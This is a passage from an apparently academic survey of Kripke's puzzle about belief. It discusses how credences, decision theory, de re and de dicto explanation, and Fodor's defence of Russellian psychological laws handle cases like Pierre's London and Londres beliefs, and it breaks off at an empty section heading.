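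Goodman and Lederman also argue that everyone has to allow for some changes of context. In an example they adapt from Stephen Schiffer, Thelma sees a thief limping away with her purse. The thief, Shorty, arrives early for the police line-up so that she won't see him walk, and she can't pick him out. Shorty's friend later tells the story, and says both that Thelma knew Shorty limped and that she didn't know Shorty limped. We understand both remarks. The friend uses only one name, so a Fregean can't explain this by a difference between names and has to let the sense of "Shorty" change between the two remarks.

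### Has the question been answered?

Kripke would probably reply that the friend and the neighbour have received useful information about Pierre, but that it doesn't settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. He had already rejected descriptions that leave this question open, even if they are complete in every other way. Saying that Pierre believes it in one conversation and not in another may look like another such description.

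The contextualist can reply that they have not replaced Kripke's question. The friend and the neighbour each ask it in the usual words, and each gets a plain answer. The contextualist refuses only to answer it apart from any particular conversation. If someone in California phones someone in London, "What time is it?" has a correct answer for each place, and it would be odd to insist on knowing what time it *really* is. Jones similarly thinks that Kripke's question seems badly posed outside any natural setting.

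But people know about time zones, whereas hardly anyone feels that a question about belief is incomplete in this way. The contextualist can reasonably explain this. Marie has only one notion of London, so a question about her opinion of the city has the same answer in every conversation. Most people are like Marie about most things, and we can ignore the difference between notions until we meet someone like Pierre. This also suggests a repair to the disquotation principle: someone who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes what it expresses, *in any conversation about the notions behind that assent*. The addition changes nothing for Marie, so the usual inferences are safe, as Kripke demanded, but in Pierre's case it stops us from assuming that what we told the friend also holds in our conversation with the neighbour.

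The repaired principle is useful only to the extent that we can tell which notion a conversation is about. Crimmins and Perry admit that they have no general method for telling, and that a complete, systematic account may be next to impossible. Shorty's friend managed without one, but their work doesn't give philosophers rules for finding the right answer in advance.

The reply explains how the reporter can say both "he believes it" and "he doesn't" without contradiction, but it does less to resolve the conflict between Pierre's own beliefs. According to Crimmins and Perry, the contents of his two beliefs are still that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, which can't both be true. They excuse him because the beliefs contain different notions that he has never linked, which is close to what Salmon says about guises. Richard instead counts the believer's own words, or something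 like them in the mind, as part of what a person believes, so what Pierre believes with "Londres" is not exactly what he denies with "London".

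## What will Pierre do, and which description of Pierre's mind predicts it?

The friend in Paris who was thinking of giving Pierre a weekend in "Londres" might also wonder how much Pierre would pay for one himself. Saying that Pierre believes that London is pretty doesn't answer this, even in the right conversation, because it leaves out how sure he is.

The most common rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value. In *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani (2017) illustrates it with her own decision about whether to take driving lessons. She gives a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.8 to having a natural ability to drive and 0.2 to lacking it. Being able to drive but short of money is worth 100 to her, being short of money and still unable to drive is worth 0, and keeping the money without learning is worth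 40. The expected value of taking lessons is therefore 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, which is more than 40, so by this rule she should take them.

### Two prices for one weekend

Suppose a weekend in a pretty city is worth 100 euros to Pierre and a weekend in an ugly one is worth nothing. He is 90% sure of what he would express as "Londres est jolie". He is only 10% sure that "London is pretty" is true, since he dislikes the parts of the city he has seen but hasn't seen all of it. While he is away on business, a French agency offers him a weekend in "Londres" and an English agency offers him one in "London". He will pay up to 90 euros for the first and up to 10 for the second, although both agencies would put him in the same hotel.

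Pierre is also willing to bet. One bet pays 100 euros if Londres is pretty. It is worth 90 euros to him, so he buys it for 80. Another pays 100 euros if London is not pretty, and he buys it for 80 for the same reason. The city is either pretty or not, so exactly one of the bets will pay. He has spent 160 euros and will get back 100, so he is certain to lose 60.

He doesn't expect this, because he thinks there are two cities and therefore four ways things could turn out. If he treats his two opinions as independent of each other, the bets look like this to him:

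| How things might be | Pierre's probability | First bet pays | Second bet pays | Gain after paying 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Londres pretty, London pretty | 9% | 100 | 0 | −60 |
| Londres pretty, London ugly | 81% | 100 | 100 | +40 |
| Londres ugly, London pretty | 1% | 0 | 0 | −160 |
| Londres ugly, London ugly | 9% | 0 | 100 | −60 |

By his calculation he will gain 20 euros on average. But only the outcomes in the first and last rows are possible, and he loses 60 euros in both.

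Decision theorists call a set of bets that is bound to lose a *Dutch book*, and many take willingness to accept one as a sign of irrational credences. In a typical example, someone pays 80 for a bet that it will rain tomorrow and 80 for a bet that it won't. That person could discover the mistake by arithmetic alone, but Pierre's arithmetic is correct, and he couldn't discover the loss without learning that London is Londres. Anyone who sells him both bets profits from knowing something he doesn't, like someone who takes bets on a race after hearing the result.

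Suppose we try to describe Pierre by his attitude to a single proposition, that London is pretty, and let p be the probability he gives it. A weekend in London is worth p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0 = 100p to him. He will pay up to 90 for one trip, so p = 0.9, and up to 10 for the other, so p = 0.1.

The bets cause the same problem without requiring exact figures. Pierre buys the first for 80 only if 100p is at least 80, and the second only if 100(1 − p) is at least 80. So p would have to be both at least 0.8 and at most 0.2, which is impossible.

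If we average his two opinions and set p at 0.5, we predict that he will pay 50 for either trip and refuse both bets, but Pierre is keen to buy both bets. Treating his opinion as vague, somewhere between 10% and 90%, also fails, because people with vague opinions tend to be cautious and refuse both bets. Changing his desires doesn't help either. If a weekend in London is worth *a* to him if the city is pretty and *b* if it is ugly, the trip is worth pa + (1 − p)b whichever agency sells it.

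If Pierre found out that there is only one city, he would rule out the two middle rows of the table. The remaining two were equally likely, so (assuming the discovery itself isn't evidence about how the city looks) he would be 50% sure that it is pretty, and would pay 50 euros for either trip. This fits Goldstein's suggestion that he would have no reason to keep one of his opinions rather than the other. Before the discovery, he can be at most 20% sure that London is Londres. If they are the same city, then both are pretty or both are ugly, and given his figures, he can't think either of these more than 10% likely.

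### What the probabilities attach to

Pierre's choices make sense if we give him two probabilities, one for each guise. In *Austin and Chalmers on two tubes cases*, Schwarz asks why Pierre tries to buy a ticket to London at a French travel agency *in London*, and concludes that the probabilities we use to explain behaviour must be sensitive to guises.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses probability to argue against *Russellianism* (which he calls referentialism), the view that the content of a belief or desire consists only of which things it is about and which properties it attributes to them, however the person thinks of them. He set out the argument in *Probability and Propositions*, a 2006 draft of what became *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011). He thinks the debate about belief reports has reached a stalemate, because Russellians can always say that a report which sounds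 false is only misleading. He expects them to find it harder to explain away a conflict with a successful theory of how people should change their opinions when they get new evidence.

In one of his examples, the lawyer Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has a certain property P. Schizophrenia affects one in ten people with P, one in five people with another property, Q, and nine in ten people with both. Utterson doesn't know whether Jekyll has Q, so his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, but it would be 0.9 if he learned that Jekyll has Q. He then meets Mr Hyde and sees that Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, so a Russellian thinks the proposition Utterson has just learned *is* the proposition that Jekyll has Q. By the ordinary rule for updating credences, he should now be 90% sure that Jekyll has schizophrenia. But he has no reason to connect Hyde with Jekyll, and it would be foolish to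 change his mind about Jekyll.

A Russellian might say that Utterson has the higher credence without realising it, much as Salmon says that Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is Superman. Chalmers answers that the cases differ because Lois accepts the proposition under one guise, while there is no guise under which Utterson's credence that the man has schizophrenia is 0.9. It is 0.1 when he thinks of the man as Jekyll and at most 0.2 when he thinks of him as Hyde.

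In another case, updating works well if we ignore Russellianism. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote letters to newspapers in northern California. Many people thought she was the novelist Thomas Pynchon, until the English professor Don Foster compared the texts and concluded that she was an obscure poet, Tom Hawkins. Chalmers simplifies the story by supposing that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and that the similarities he found had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if she wasn't. His credence that she was Hawkins should then rise to (0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99. But for a Russellian, the proposition that Tinasky is Hawkins is the proposition that Tinasky is Tinasky. Foster was certain of that all along, so a Russellian would have to say that his research taught him nothing about who she was.

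Foster and Utterson can be ideal reasoners, of the kind probability theory describes, without knowing who is who. Chalmers points out that both could reason as well as the Vulcans in *Star Trek* and nothing would change. If an ideal reasoner had to know every true identity, it would also know nearly everything else and have no use for probabilities. This is because, for any sentence, we could introduce "Fred" as a name for its truth value, and anyone who knew whether Fred is the truth value *true* would know whether the sentence is true.

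A better reply is to keep Russellian propositions and say that Pierre has one set of credences under his French guise and another under his English one. But he also has opinions that involve both guises. He is 81% sure that Londres is pretty and London is not, and would pay up to 81 euros for a bet on that. Neither set alone contains this credence, and Chalmers argues that probability theory gives no guidance about how separate sets should interact. A single set works much better, with each credence attached to a proposition together with a guise. Credences are then not about referential contents alone, as Chalmers argues.

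We could also attach the numbers to sentences, but Chalmers asks whose. We can't use our own, because we may have only one name where the other person has two, as when we report Pierre's beliefs in English. If we use the other person's, we leave out people who haven't put their thought into words. Chalmers imagines Fred in a hall of mirrors, where he seems to see hundreds of red balls but knows that there are only three. Fred looks at one reflection on his left and one on his right and wonders whether they show the same ball. His credence that they do is about a third, though he may not have put the thought into words, even to himself.

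### What is Pierre unsure about?

The two middle rows of Pierre's table describe one of London and Londres as pretty and the other as ugly, although they are the same city. It isn't obvious what possibility such a row could represent. Decision theorists often treat the things people are unsure about as possible worlds, and on the Millian view there is no possible world in which London is pretty and Londres is not.

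Chalmers's answer uses *centred worlds*. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, and it represents a way things might be for someone in a particular position. We can ask how confident Pierre should be in a sentence, given a complete description of such a world and his place in it that doesn't use names like "London". If the city he had heard about in France is beautiful in that world, he should accept "Londres est jolie". If the streets around him are typical of the whole city, he should reject "London is pretty". So each sentence corresponds to a different set of centred worlds, and he can give each set its own probability. The beautiful Bristol and decayed London that Lewis imagined belong to the second row of the table.

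No one could read a description of a whole world, but Chalmers thinks probability theory already involves idealisations like this. He also needs the description to settle every question Pierre might have. He regards this as a substantial claim and has defended it elsewhere. On Schwarz's simpler view, probabilities attach only to guises. Ralph gives a high probability to the man in the brown hat being a spy and a low probability to the man at the beach being one. Schwarz thinks these probabilities are all we need to predict Ralph's behaviour.

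Russellians can accept that these models work. In his *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*, Chalmers takes Braun, who defends Russellianism, to accept that Russellianism about "objects of belief" is false if the phrase just means whatever a probabilistic analysis assigns credences to. Fitts (2020) thinks this doesn't tell us much about belief itself, because the things assigned credences are part of a model, and we shouldn't confuse a model with what it represents. The London Underground map, for example, is useful even though the tracks aren't as straight as its lines.

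Fitts's objection may protect Russellianism as an account of what Pierre's beliefs are about. But someone selling him weekends in London still needs a model with two numbers, one for "London" and one for "Londres".

Mahtani's *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), a summary of her book of the same year, defends the claim that it matters how we refer to things when we report credences. For example, Tom can have a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is a writer, although they are the same man. She supports this claim with considerations about bets and choices, omniscience, and updating. She then considers several ways of adapting a view like Salmon's to credences, and argues that each either commits us to her claim or faces serious problems.

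According to Salmon, Pierre believes a proposition if he agrees to it under at least one guise. The closest equivalent for degrees of belief would be that his credence in a proposition is the highest he has under any guise. Pierre would then be 90% sure that London is pretty and 90% sure that it isn't, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation have to add up to 100%. If we say instead that he is 90% sure that London is pretty under one guise and 10% sure under another, his credences under each guise can add up to 100%, but we have accepted that the guise matters.

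The point also applies to the actions in a decision problem. Pierre thinks he can go to Londres, go to London or stay where he is. If we treat the first two options as one because they lead to the same hotel, we can no longer represent the choice he thinks he is making. Mahtani argues that how we represent someone's decision depends on how we describe the actions, outcomes and states of the world involved.

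This has consequences even for people who aren't confused. Economists and philosophers often use a principle that, roughly, we should prefer one policy to another if everyone's prospects under it are at least as good and someone's are better. For example, a council could pay Ann and Bob 40 euros each, or it could let a coin that has already landed, but that nobody has looked at, decide which of them gets 100 euros and which gets nothing. Ann's and Bob's prospects under the second policy are each worth 50 euros, so it looks better for both. But if we call whichever of them the coin favours "Lucky" and the other "Luckless", then Luckless is certain to get nothing under the second policy and would get 40 euros under the first. Lucky and Luckless are the same two people as Ann and Bob. Mahtani thinks the principle is incoherent until we specify how to pick out the people whose prospects we are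 comparing, and she proposes a revision.

She is less confident about what credences attach to. She considers centred worlds and similar proposals, as well as impossible worlds, in which Orwell can be a writer while Blair is not. She thinks all of them face difficulties, and that the choice among them will affect everyone who uses credences.

### One clause, two beliefs

People usually explain what others do by reporting their beliefs with a *that-clause*, such as "that London is pretty", without mentioning numbers or guises. In a 1988 paper, *Social Content and Psychological Content*, the philosopher Brian Loar argued that these clauses don't capture the content that explains what people do.

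Loar distinguished two kinds of content, as Pitt explains in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*. A belief's *psychological content* is how the believer conceives of things, and it depends on what the believer would infer from the belief. Its *social content* is what the that-clause used to report it expresses, given what the words mean in the public language. Loar held that only psychological content matters for psychological explanation, and that two beliefs can differ in psychological content even when the same that-clause is true of both.

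Pierre's contradiction is a distraction here, so let us get rid of it. Suppose his neighbours take him to a park one sunny day, and he begins to assent to "London is pretty". He still thinks that Londres is a different city and that it is pretty too. The argument then goes like this:

1. Pierre has two beliefs, one from France and one from the park. The first makes him willing to pay for the French agency's weekend, and the second makes him willing to renew his lease.
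2. He could give up either without the other. If he read in a French newspaper that developers had ruined Londres, he would stop wanting the weekend but would still renew the lease.
3. So the two beliefs differ in psychological content.
4. But "Pierre believes that London is pretty" correctly reports each of them, even when we read it de dicto.
5. So the clause "that London is pretty" doesn't determine the psychological content of the belief it reports.

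Using "Londres" to report the first belief won't avoid the conclusion in Peter's case, because he uses the same name, "Paderewski", for what he thinks are two men. Suppose he hears that the statesman once played beautifully at a dinner party. He now assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" with the statesman in mind, just as he already did with the pianist in mind. He has two beliefs that he would express in the same words. If he reads that the pianist was a fraud whose recordings were someone else's, he will give up only one of them.

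The same thing can happen with two people. Marie, who has never left France, and a Londoner who is proud of his street can both believe that London is pretty. If they were shown an unlabelled photograph of that street, only the Londoner would take it as showing how pretty London is. But this could be because the Londoner has other beliefs that Marie lacks, such as that the street is in London. The argument is stronger with Pierre alone, because he has the same desires and the same other beliefs alongside both of his beliefs about London, so only the way he thinks of the city can explain why those two beliefs lead him to do different things.

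Loar was responding to a thought experiment by Tyler Burge. Anna (the name is Pitt's) tells her doctor that she has arthritis in her thigh. She is wrong, because "arthritis" applies only to diseases of the joints. In an imagined community where the word also covers diseases of the muscles, a woman with exactly the same physical history says the same thing and is right. Burge concluded that the two women have different beliefs, although nothing inside them differs, and that what people think therefore depends partly on their language community.

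Gabriel Segal describes Loar's argument as turning the arthritis case into a Paderewski case. Alf, who already knows the English word, goes to France and learns to use the word "arthrite" competently without realising that it means the same as "arthritis". He could then think that he has arthritis but not *arthrite*, and refuse a French pharmacist's pills for the disease he is already treating at home. The two words have the same public meaning, so that meaning can't explain why he takes one set of pills and not the other. Burge may be right about what that-clauses report, but this gives us no reason to think that Alf's behaviour depends on what they report.

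Sarah Patterson (1990), in *The explanatory role of belief ascriptions*, questions whether ordinary reports always work as Burge suggests. She gives examples in which people explaining an action don't distinguish thoughts by the agent's language community. This fits how we would talk about Alf. If someone asked why he had refused the pills, we would say that he thinks *arthrite* is some other disease, not that he believes he doesn't have arthritis. Loar is right that the standard clause can be useless for explaining what someone does, but it doesn't follow that people have to use it.

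Pitt shares Loar's interest in how things seem to the believer, but thinks Loar conceded too much to Burge. He discusses another of Loar's characters, Paul, who mistakenly thinks that "cat" names two different kinds of animal. In Pitt's version, one is the ordinary cat and the other is a giant salamander that looks like a cat. Paul believes that his neighbour owns one of the salamanders. Paul's aunt Lydia hears him mutter that "that cat" is out stalking crickets again, and reports that he believes there is a cat in the neighbour's garden. If her report is literally true, Paul's belief has the social content that the animal is a mammal and the psychological content that it is an amphibian. Unlike Pierre, who has a separate belief for each content, Paul has only one belief, and Pitt finds it implausible that a single belief could have two contents that contradict each other.

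He would say instead that Lydia's report is good enough for practical purposes but not literally true. People often accept inexact reports because they need to know only roughly what someone is thinking about and means to do. This seems right about Lydia, although her report would mislead anyone trying to predict what Paul will do next, since someone who thinks there is a giant salamander next door might phone a zoo.

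Pitt also disputes Loar's claim that "we lack forms of words conventionally designed for reporting personal conceivings." If Paul can think of cats in his own way, Pitt sees no reason why a that-clause couldn't express what he thinks, especially when Paul is reporting his own belief. But Pitt sets aside Loar's cases about names and translation, which he rejects for reasons he gives elsewhere. Those cases are harder for his suggestion. Peter may know exactly which belief he means when he says, "I believe that Paderewski had musical talent," but his listener doesn't, and neither does anyone else who wants to predict what he will do.

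A content can exist even if we have no that-clause for it. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, rejects the opposite assumption, which he identifies as a hidden premise in an argument against contents that don't depend on the outside world. To show how guises guide behaviour, he describes someone who doesn't know what the singer Pavarotti looks like. This person says no when asked whether Pavarotti is fat, but yes when asked whether the man on the television, who is Pavarotti, is fat. We can easily understand and predict these answers without finding a clause that gives the exact content of either thought.

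### Why this city?

De re reports wrongly predict that Jones will buy the book by Tully, which may suggest that they can't explain what people do. Most philosophers have denied that such reports explain actions. Sean Crawford (2012), in *De Re and De Dicto Explanation of Action*, argues that they do, but that they explain something different from what de dicto reports explain.

Crawford distinguishes what people are *trying* to do from what they are *doing*. Oedipus is trying to marry Jocasta because he believes that this will please the Thebans. She is his mother, so he is also marrying his mother, though he is not trying to. To show why an act seemed reasonable to the person who did it, we have to describe things as that person would, so we need de dicto reports. But Oedipus had no reason to marry his mother, so no de dicto report could supply one. He ended up married to her because he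 wanted to please the Thebans and believed, *of his mother*, that marrying her would do so.

Crawford makes the same point about prediction with a new story about Quine's Ralph. Ralph is a patriot who never misses a chance to shake hands with a pillar of the community and would never knowingly shake hands with a spy. At a party he sees the mayor, who is a pillar of the community, talking to Ortcutt, who is a spy. Ralph walks towards them with his hand out. We know that he is trying to shake hands with a pillar of the community, but we can't predict whose hand he will shake unless we also know which of the two men he believes to be one. He will shake the spy's hand if he believes that Ortcutt is the pillar of the community.

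The travel agent in Schwarz's example needs an explanation of this kind. A man walks into a French travel agency in London and asks for a ticket to London. The agent wants to know why he is trying to buy a ticket to the city he is already in. The de dicto explanation is that he wants to visit Londres, which he thinks is pretty, but this doesn't answer the agent's question. The answer is that he heard about this city in France and doesn't realise that he is now in it.

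Schwarz might reply that we don't need de re beliefs for this. He challenges his readers to find something Ralph does that Ralph wouldn't do if he had only beliefs about "the man in the brown hat" and "the man on the beach". We could describe how Pierre thinks of Londres and add, as a separate fact about the world, that the place he is thinking of is London. Several philosophers have proposed explaining actions in two parts like this, one about the agent's mind and one about the agent's surroundings.

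Crawford thinks the two-part method can explain what people do to a thing, but not why they do it intentionally. Oedipus intentionally kisses Jocasta but does not intentionally kiss his mother. If we say only that he intentionally puckered his lips and that Jocasta was there to receive the kiss, we can replace "Jocasta" with "his mother" and still speak truly, so we are no longer explaining the act as Oedipus saw it.

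His other objection is about Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger. Suppose that, by coincidence, a real dagger that looks just like it is in exactly the same place. Macbeth reaches for the dagger he sees and finds himself holding the real one. Everything in his mind is as it would be if he had seen the real dagger, and the real dagger is where it would have been. But he didn't intend to take hold of the real dagger, because he didn't know it was there. Crawford concludes that taking hold of it counts as something Macbeth did, and not just something that happened, only if he intended, *of that dagger*, to take hold of it.

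A defender of the two-part method could require the dagger to cause what Macbeth sees. This would deal with the example, and a similar condition would connect Pierre's thoughts about Londres with the city the stories were about. But this connection between the thing acted on and the agent's way of thinking of it is nearly all we need for the de re report to be true. The two sides may then disagree mainly about whether to call the connection part of Pierre's psychology.

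Pierre causes more trouble for the other half of Crawford's account. Crawford holds that we can't truly report a belief de dicto with a sentence that the believer understands and sincerely denies. Pierre denies "London is pretty", so by this rule we can't explain his purchase from the French agency by saying, in English, that he believes London is pretty. We have to borrow the word "Londres" or describe the city as the one he heard about. In a note, Crawford says that Kripke's stories don't refute his view that reason limits which de dicto reports can be true together, because Peter takes the two uses of "Paderewski" to refer to different men. This explains why Peter isn't irrational, but not how to report what he believes.

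De re explanation also faces the well-known objection that it seems able to explain whatever Pierre does. He believes of London that it is pretty, and also believes of London that it isn't. The first belief would explain his buying a weekend there, and the second would explain his refusing one. In a later chapter, *De Re Explanation of Action in Context, the Problem of "Near Contraries" and Belief Fragmentation*, Crawford answers this objection with a contextualist theory, on which context affects how such explanations work. That seems promising when we already know what Pierre has done. If he has just bought the French agency's weekend, the relevant belief is clearly the one he acquired in France.

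Predicting what he will do is harder. Suppose both agencies are charging 50 euros and a friend wants to meet him when he arrives. She can't work out from de re reports alone whether he is coming, because the beliefs they attribute to him support both accepting and refusing. If she knows that he thinks of the two offers under different guises, and how sure he is under each, she can work out that he will accept the French one and turn down the English one. But she also has to know that Londres is London to know where to meet him.

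## Can rules linking belief to action ignore how a thing is thought of?

People usually predict each other well without considering guises. For example, we can predict that Mr Xi will walk to the fridge without knowing how he thinks of the fridge. Russellians think the general rules behind such predictions can leave out guises and mention only content as they understand it, or *referential content*. They can admit that someone selling bets to Pierre has to keep track of his two guises, but they regard him as an exception and think we shouldn't rewrite the rules to cover him. Kripke had cited the proverb that hard cases make bad law, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor repeated it in defending the Russellian view.

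### Fred and his vain neighbour

Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, discuss one such rule, which they label (R):

> Other things being equal, if x wants to be in y's good favour and believes that y is vain, x will flatter y.

In this rule, "wants" and "believes" report only referential content. (Almotahari and Gray word the rule more awkwardly to avoid suggesting a guise.) The rule is a *ceteris paribus law*, meaning that it holds other things being equal and so tolerates some exceptions, such as someone who is too drunk to flatter anybody.

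Fred wants his neighbour, Samuel Clemens, to like him. A mutual friend persuades Fred that Clemens is immensely vain, so Fred writes Clemens a fawning letter, as (R) would lead us to expect.

Now suppose the friend tells him instead that Mark Twain is vain. Twain is Clemens, but Fred knows Twain only as a famous author and has no particular wish to please him. He believes his friend but does not write the letter. Yet there is a man whose favour he still wants and whom he now believes to be vain, so according to (R) he should write it. Suppose also that he is sober and rested and has nothing else to do. The only difference from the first case is that he wants the man's favour under one guise and believes him to be vain under another.

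Russellians can accept that Fred has two guises, and Salmon's account of belief includes guises. They say that guises are part of the mechanism that makes the rules true and that the rules needn't mention them, just as a biologist's generalisations about hearts needn't mention the chemistry of muscle. But they still have to explain why Fred isn't a counterexample to (R).

Almotahari and Gray think the content of our beliefs is whatever it has to be for our best explanations of behaviour to work. If (R) is good enough as it stands, content can be purely referential, but if the rule has to distinguish Fred's guises, Russellianism faces a serious problem.

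### Fodor's defence

Fodor's defence, in his 1994 book *The Elm and the Expert*, relies on a claim about how often people are in Fred's position. Other things being equal, people who want something and believe they can bring it about will try to do so. Oedipus, one of Fodor's examples, wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could manage this, but he did nothing to avoid marrying Jocasta because he didn't know she was his mother. Fodor called situations like this *Frege cases*, in which someone has attitudes about one thing under two guises without knowing that it is one thing. Jones, Fred and Pierre are in Frege cases too.

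According to Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, Fodor's main argument isn't easy to follow, but it has three premises:

1. You can't choose one thing over another unless you believe you would prefer it if you knew all the facts.
2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology of belief and desire can treat it as an accident that rational actions normally succeed.

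If people always believe, when they choose, that full knowledge wouldn't change their minds, and their choices normally succeed for good reason, then this belief must normally be true. Fodor concludes that people are normally "in epistemic equilibrium in respect of the facts on which they act", meaning that they would do the same thing even if they knew everything God knows. Mr Xi, for example, would still go to the fridge. Oedipus is an exception, because he would have called off the wedding.

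Fodor thinks Fregeans have to accept this principle too. If they do, every psychology has to treat Frege cases as aberrations, so these cases are no special problem for Russellians.

The idea behind the argument is that people must usually know the identities that matter to the success of what they do, because careful planning tends to succeed. Suppose Smith wants to live next door to Clemens and would hate to live next door to Twain, not knowing that they are the same man. If he gets his wish, he will be miserable. This happens occasionally, but if it happened all the time, people who planned carefully would get what they wanted only by luck. Officially, Fodor concludes only that, for all we know, the laws of psychology may not need to mention anything beyond referential content.

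### Is Oedipus outside the laws?

The philosopher Dennis Arjo objected that nothing about Oedipus calls for special treatment. *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*, by Almotahari and Gray, quotes him as saying that Oedipus's behaviour "seems perfectly rational and understandable", unlike that of someone who has taken LSD or suffered a blow to the head. When a drug makes someone behave strangely, we may give up on explaining the behaviour by beliefs and desires. We don't need to do that with Oedipus, because his beliefs and desires explain why he married Jocasta.

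Aydede and Robbins call people "Frege patients" if they don't know that two of their concepts pick out the same thing and are likely to act on this ignorance in a way that endangers their plans. They ask what Fodor means when he says that people are "normally" in equilibrium, and consider three answers.

He may mean that people are usually in equilibrium. This is plausible, but it gives us no reason to exclude Oedipus from the laws. Oedipus knew who was who on nearly every occasion in his life, and made disastrous mistakes only about his father and mother, so by this standard he is a normal person. Even if he weren't, we would need a further argument to show that psychological laws don't apply to unusual people.

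If being in equilibrium were part of being a normal agent, anyone who has ever confused two people in a way that mattered would fall outside the laws of psychology. Aydede and Robbins find this incredible. Sophocles could move an audience with the story of Oedipus only because they recognised Oedipus as someone with a mind like their own.

Fodor can avoid this by applying the requirement to one occasion at a time. Oedipus would then fall outside the relevant laws when he killed his father and when he married his mother, but not when he ordered his dinner. Fodor needs this result, but without some independent reason to accept the requirement, it would exclude Oedipus on those two occasions just because he was in a Frege case. The two sides disagree about whether we may do that.

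Aydede and Robbins argue that the three premises don't provide that reason. If rational actions normally succeed, and not by accident, then any particular rational action is *likely* to succeed, but it could still fail. To show that Oedipus must have been abnormal on his wedding day, Fodor would have to claim that rational actions always succeed, and never by luck. That claim would exclude every failed action from psychology. If someone had already finished the drink in the fridge, for example, we could no longer explain Mr Xi's trip by what he wanted and believed.

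Fodor told Aydede and Robbins that his principle, too, should hold only other things being equal. They reply that the principle is supposed to help us decide when other things *are* equal, so it is unclear how the principle could itself depend on that condition.

They also reject Fodor's first premise. Suppose a diabetic with a heart condition and a possibly fatal mint allergy needs sugar at once and has no time to read labels. The orange sweets on the counter contain cholesterol, which is bad for the heart, but no mint. The green ones probably contain no cholesterol, but have roughly a one in ten chance of containing mint. It is rational to take an orange one. Yet the diabetic can correctly think, "If I knew exactly what was in them, I would probably take a green one." Rational people often have to act without knowing everything, and they don't have to believe that knowing more would leave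 their choice the same.

This leaves Fodor's simpler idea that careful planning wouldn't be worthwhile if people were constantly in Frege cases. Aydede and Robbins agree, but think we can explain why planning is worthwhile without exempting anyone from the laws. Careful people act on well-justified beliefs, which tend to be true. A psychology that mentions guises fits this explanation and also explains occasional failures, so they think it is the better choice if someone can give a workable account of the extra content it needs.

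Jerome Wakefield disputes the assumption that Frege cases are rare and unsystematic. He argues that they are plentiful, and that we need beliefs and desires to explain them because Frege cases are often the reason people don't do something. For example, a driver at an airport wants to greet a passenger whom he knows only by name. He sees her walk past but doesn't greet her. According to a rule that ignores guises, he should, because he wants to greet this woman and believes that she is right in front of him. But nobody expects him to, which is why drivers hold up signs with passengers' names.

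This example also shows how Wakefield and Fodor could both be partly right. Frege cases that ruin people's plans may well be rare, as Fodor needs them to be, and Aydede and Robbins agree that they are. But they add that most people probably have two concepts of one thing somewhere without knowing it, usually with no harm done. The driver's ignorance lasts a minute and does him no harm, but it still affects what he does, and a psychology that treats every such case as an exception explains little about a common part of life. The rules also risk becoming empty. If we may call any failure an exception, "people who want favour flatter the vain" is true whatever those people do.

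### Two symbols for one man

Defenders of such rules can also accept that we need to explain what people do in Frege cases, but give the explanation at a lower level. Fodor and many others think that the mind works like a computer, by manipulating symbols in a *language of thought*. Fred has two symbols for one man, and a guise can be a symbol, which we identify by its role in his mind and not by what it refers to.

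In *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases*, Schneider thinks this approach can solve what many consider the main problem for Russellian psychology. Like Fodor, she thinks Frege cases are exceptions to rules about referential content, but she adds a principle about what happens in them. According to Rupert's *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, the principle is that, other things being equal, someone will *appear* to act irrationally towards a thing if they have two symbols for it, haven't linked them as symbols for the same thing, and need to link them to succeed.

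This fits Pierre, whose bets look foolish although his reasoning is sound. But the principle lets us predict only that he will seem irrational, not which bets he will buy or whether he will take the French agency's weekend.

Murat Aydede, who co-wrote the paper on Frege patients, raised a further difficulty with explaining behaviour by mental symbols. Suppose Superman is real, and a villain is advancing on a crowd that includes Clark Kent. Some people run away, while others gather round Kent and beg him to put on his costume. It seems natural to say that those who run are all thinking of him with their "Clark Kent" symbol. But this would require different people to have the same symbol, and it is hard to say what that would mean. A symbol's role in someone's mind depends on all their other beliefs and memories, which no one else exactly shares. Symbols in two people's brains are also unlikely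 to match neuron for neuron.

Schneider replies that people don't have to share symbols. Each person who runs need only have *some* pair of unlinked symbols for Kent. Rupert thinks this is right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why they all run. He adds that in each of them only one of the two symbols is active at that moment, or at least only one controls what the person does, and that this symbol is linked to others that stand for such things as wearing spectacles and being mild-mannered. Those properties are the same for everyone, so Rupert can describe what the people who run have in common without assuming that they share any symbols. He calls his account quasi-syntactic because it combines facts about symbols with facts about what they refer to.

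An ordinary rule that doesn't mention guises then explains the running. Other things being equal, people who think someone is weak and mild-mannered will flee from a powerful attacker and won't ask that person to fight. Rupert thinks this also answers Arjo's complaint that symbols can't be anyone's *reasons* for acting, because the crowd's reasons are beliefs with ordinary referential content.

However, the people who run also believe that the same man is powerful and good, so another rule about referential content would predict that they ask him for help. Which rule they follow depends on which symbol is active, so their behaviour still depends on the guise, although neither rule mentions it.

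A Fregean will probably say that a symbol with links to spectacles and mild manners is a sense. Rupert denies that the links are part of what the symbol means. He thinks they seem to be part of its meaning because we learn a word largely by learning what to infer from it, so when two words support different inferences, we assume that they differ in meaning. This may well explain why people find the Fregean view natural, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Rupert's account would also be harder to apply if Pierre had learned the same few facts about Platon and Plato, because his two symbols would then have links to nearly the same properties. We might have to distinguish the symbols by the names themselves.

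### Does a good explanation have to mention the guise?

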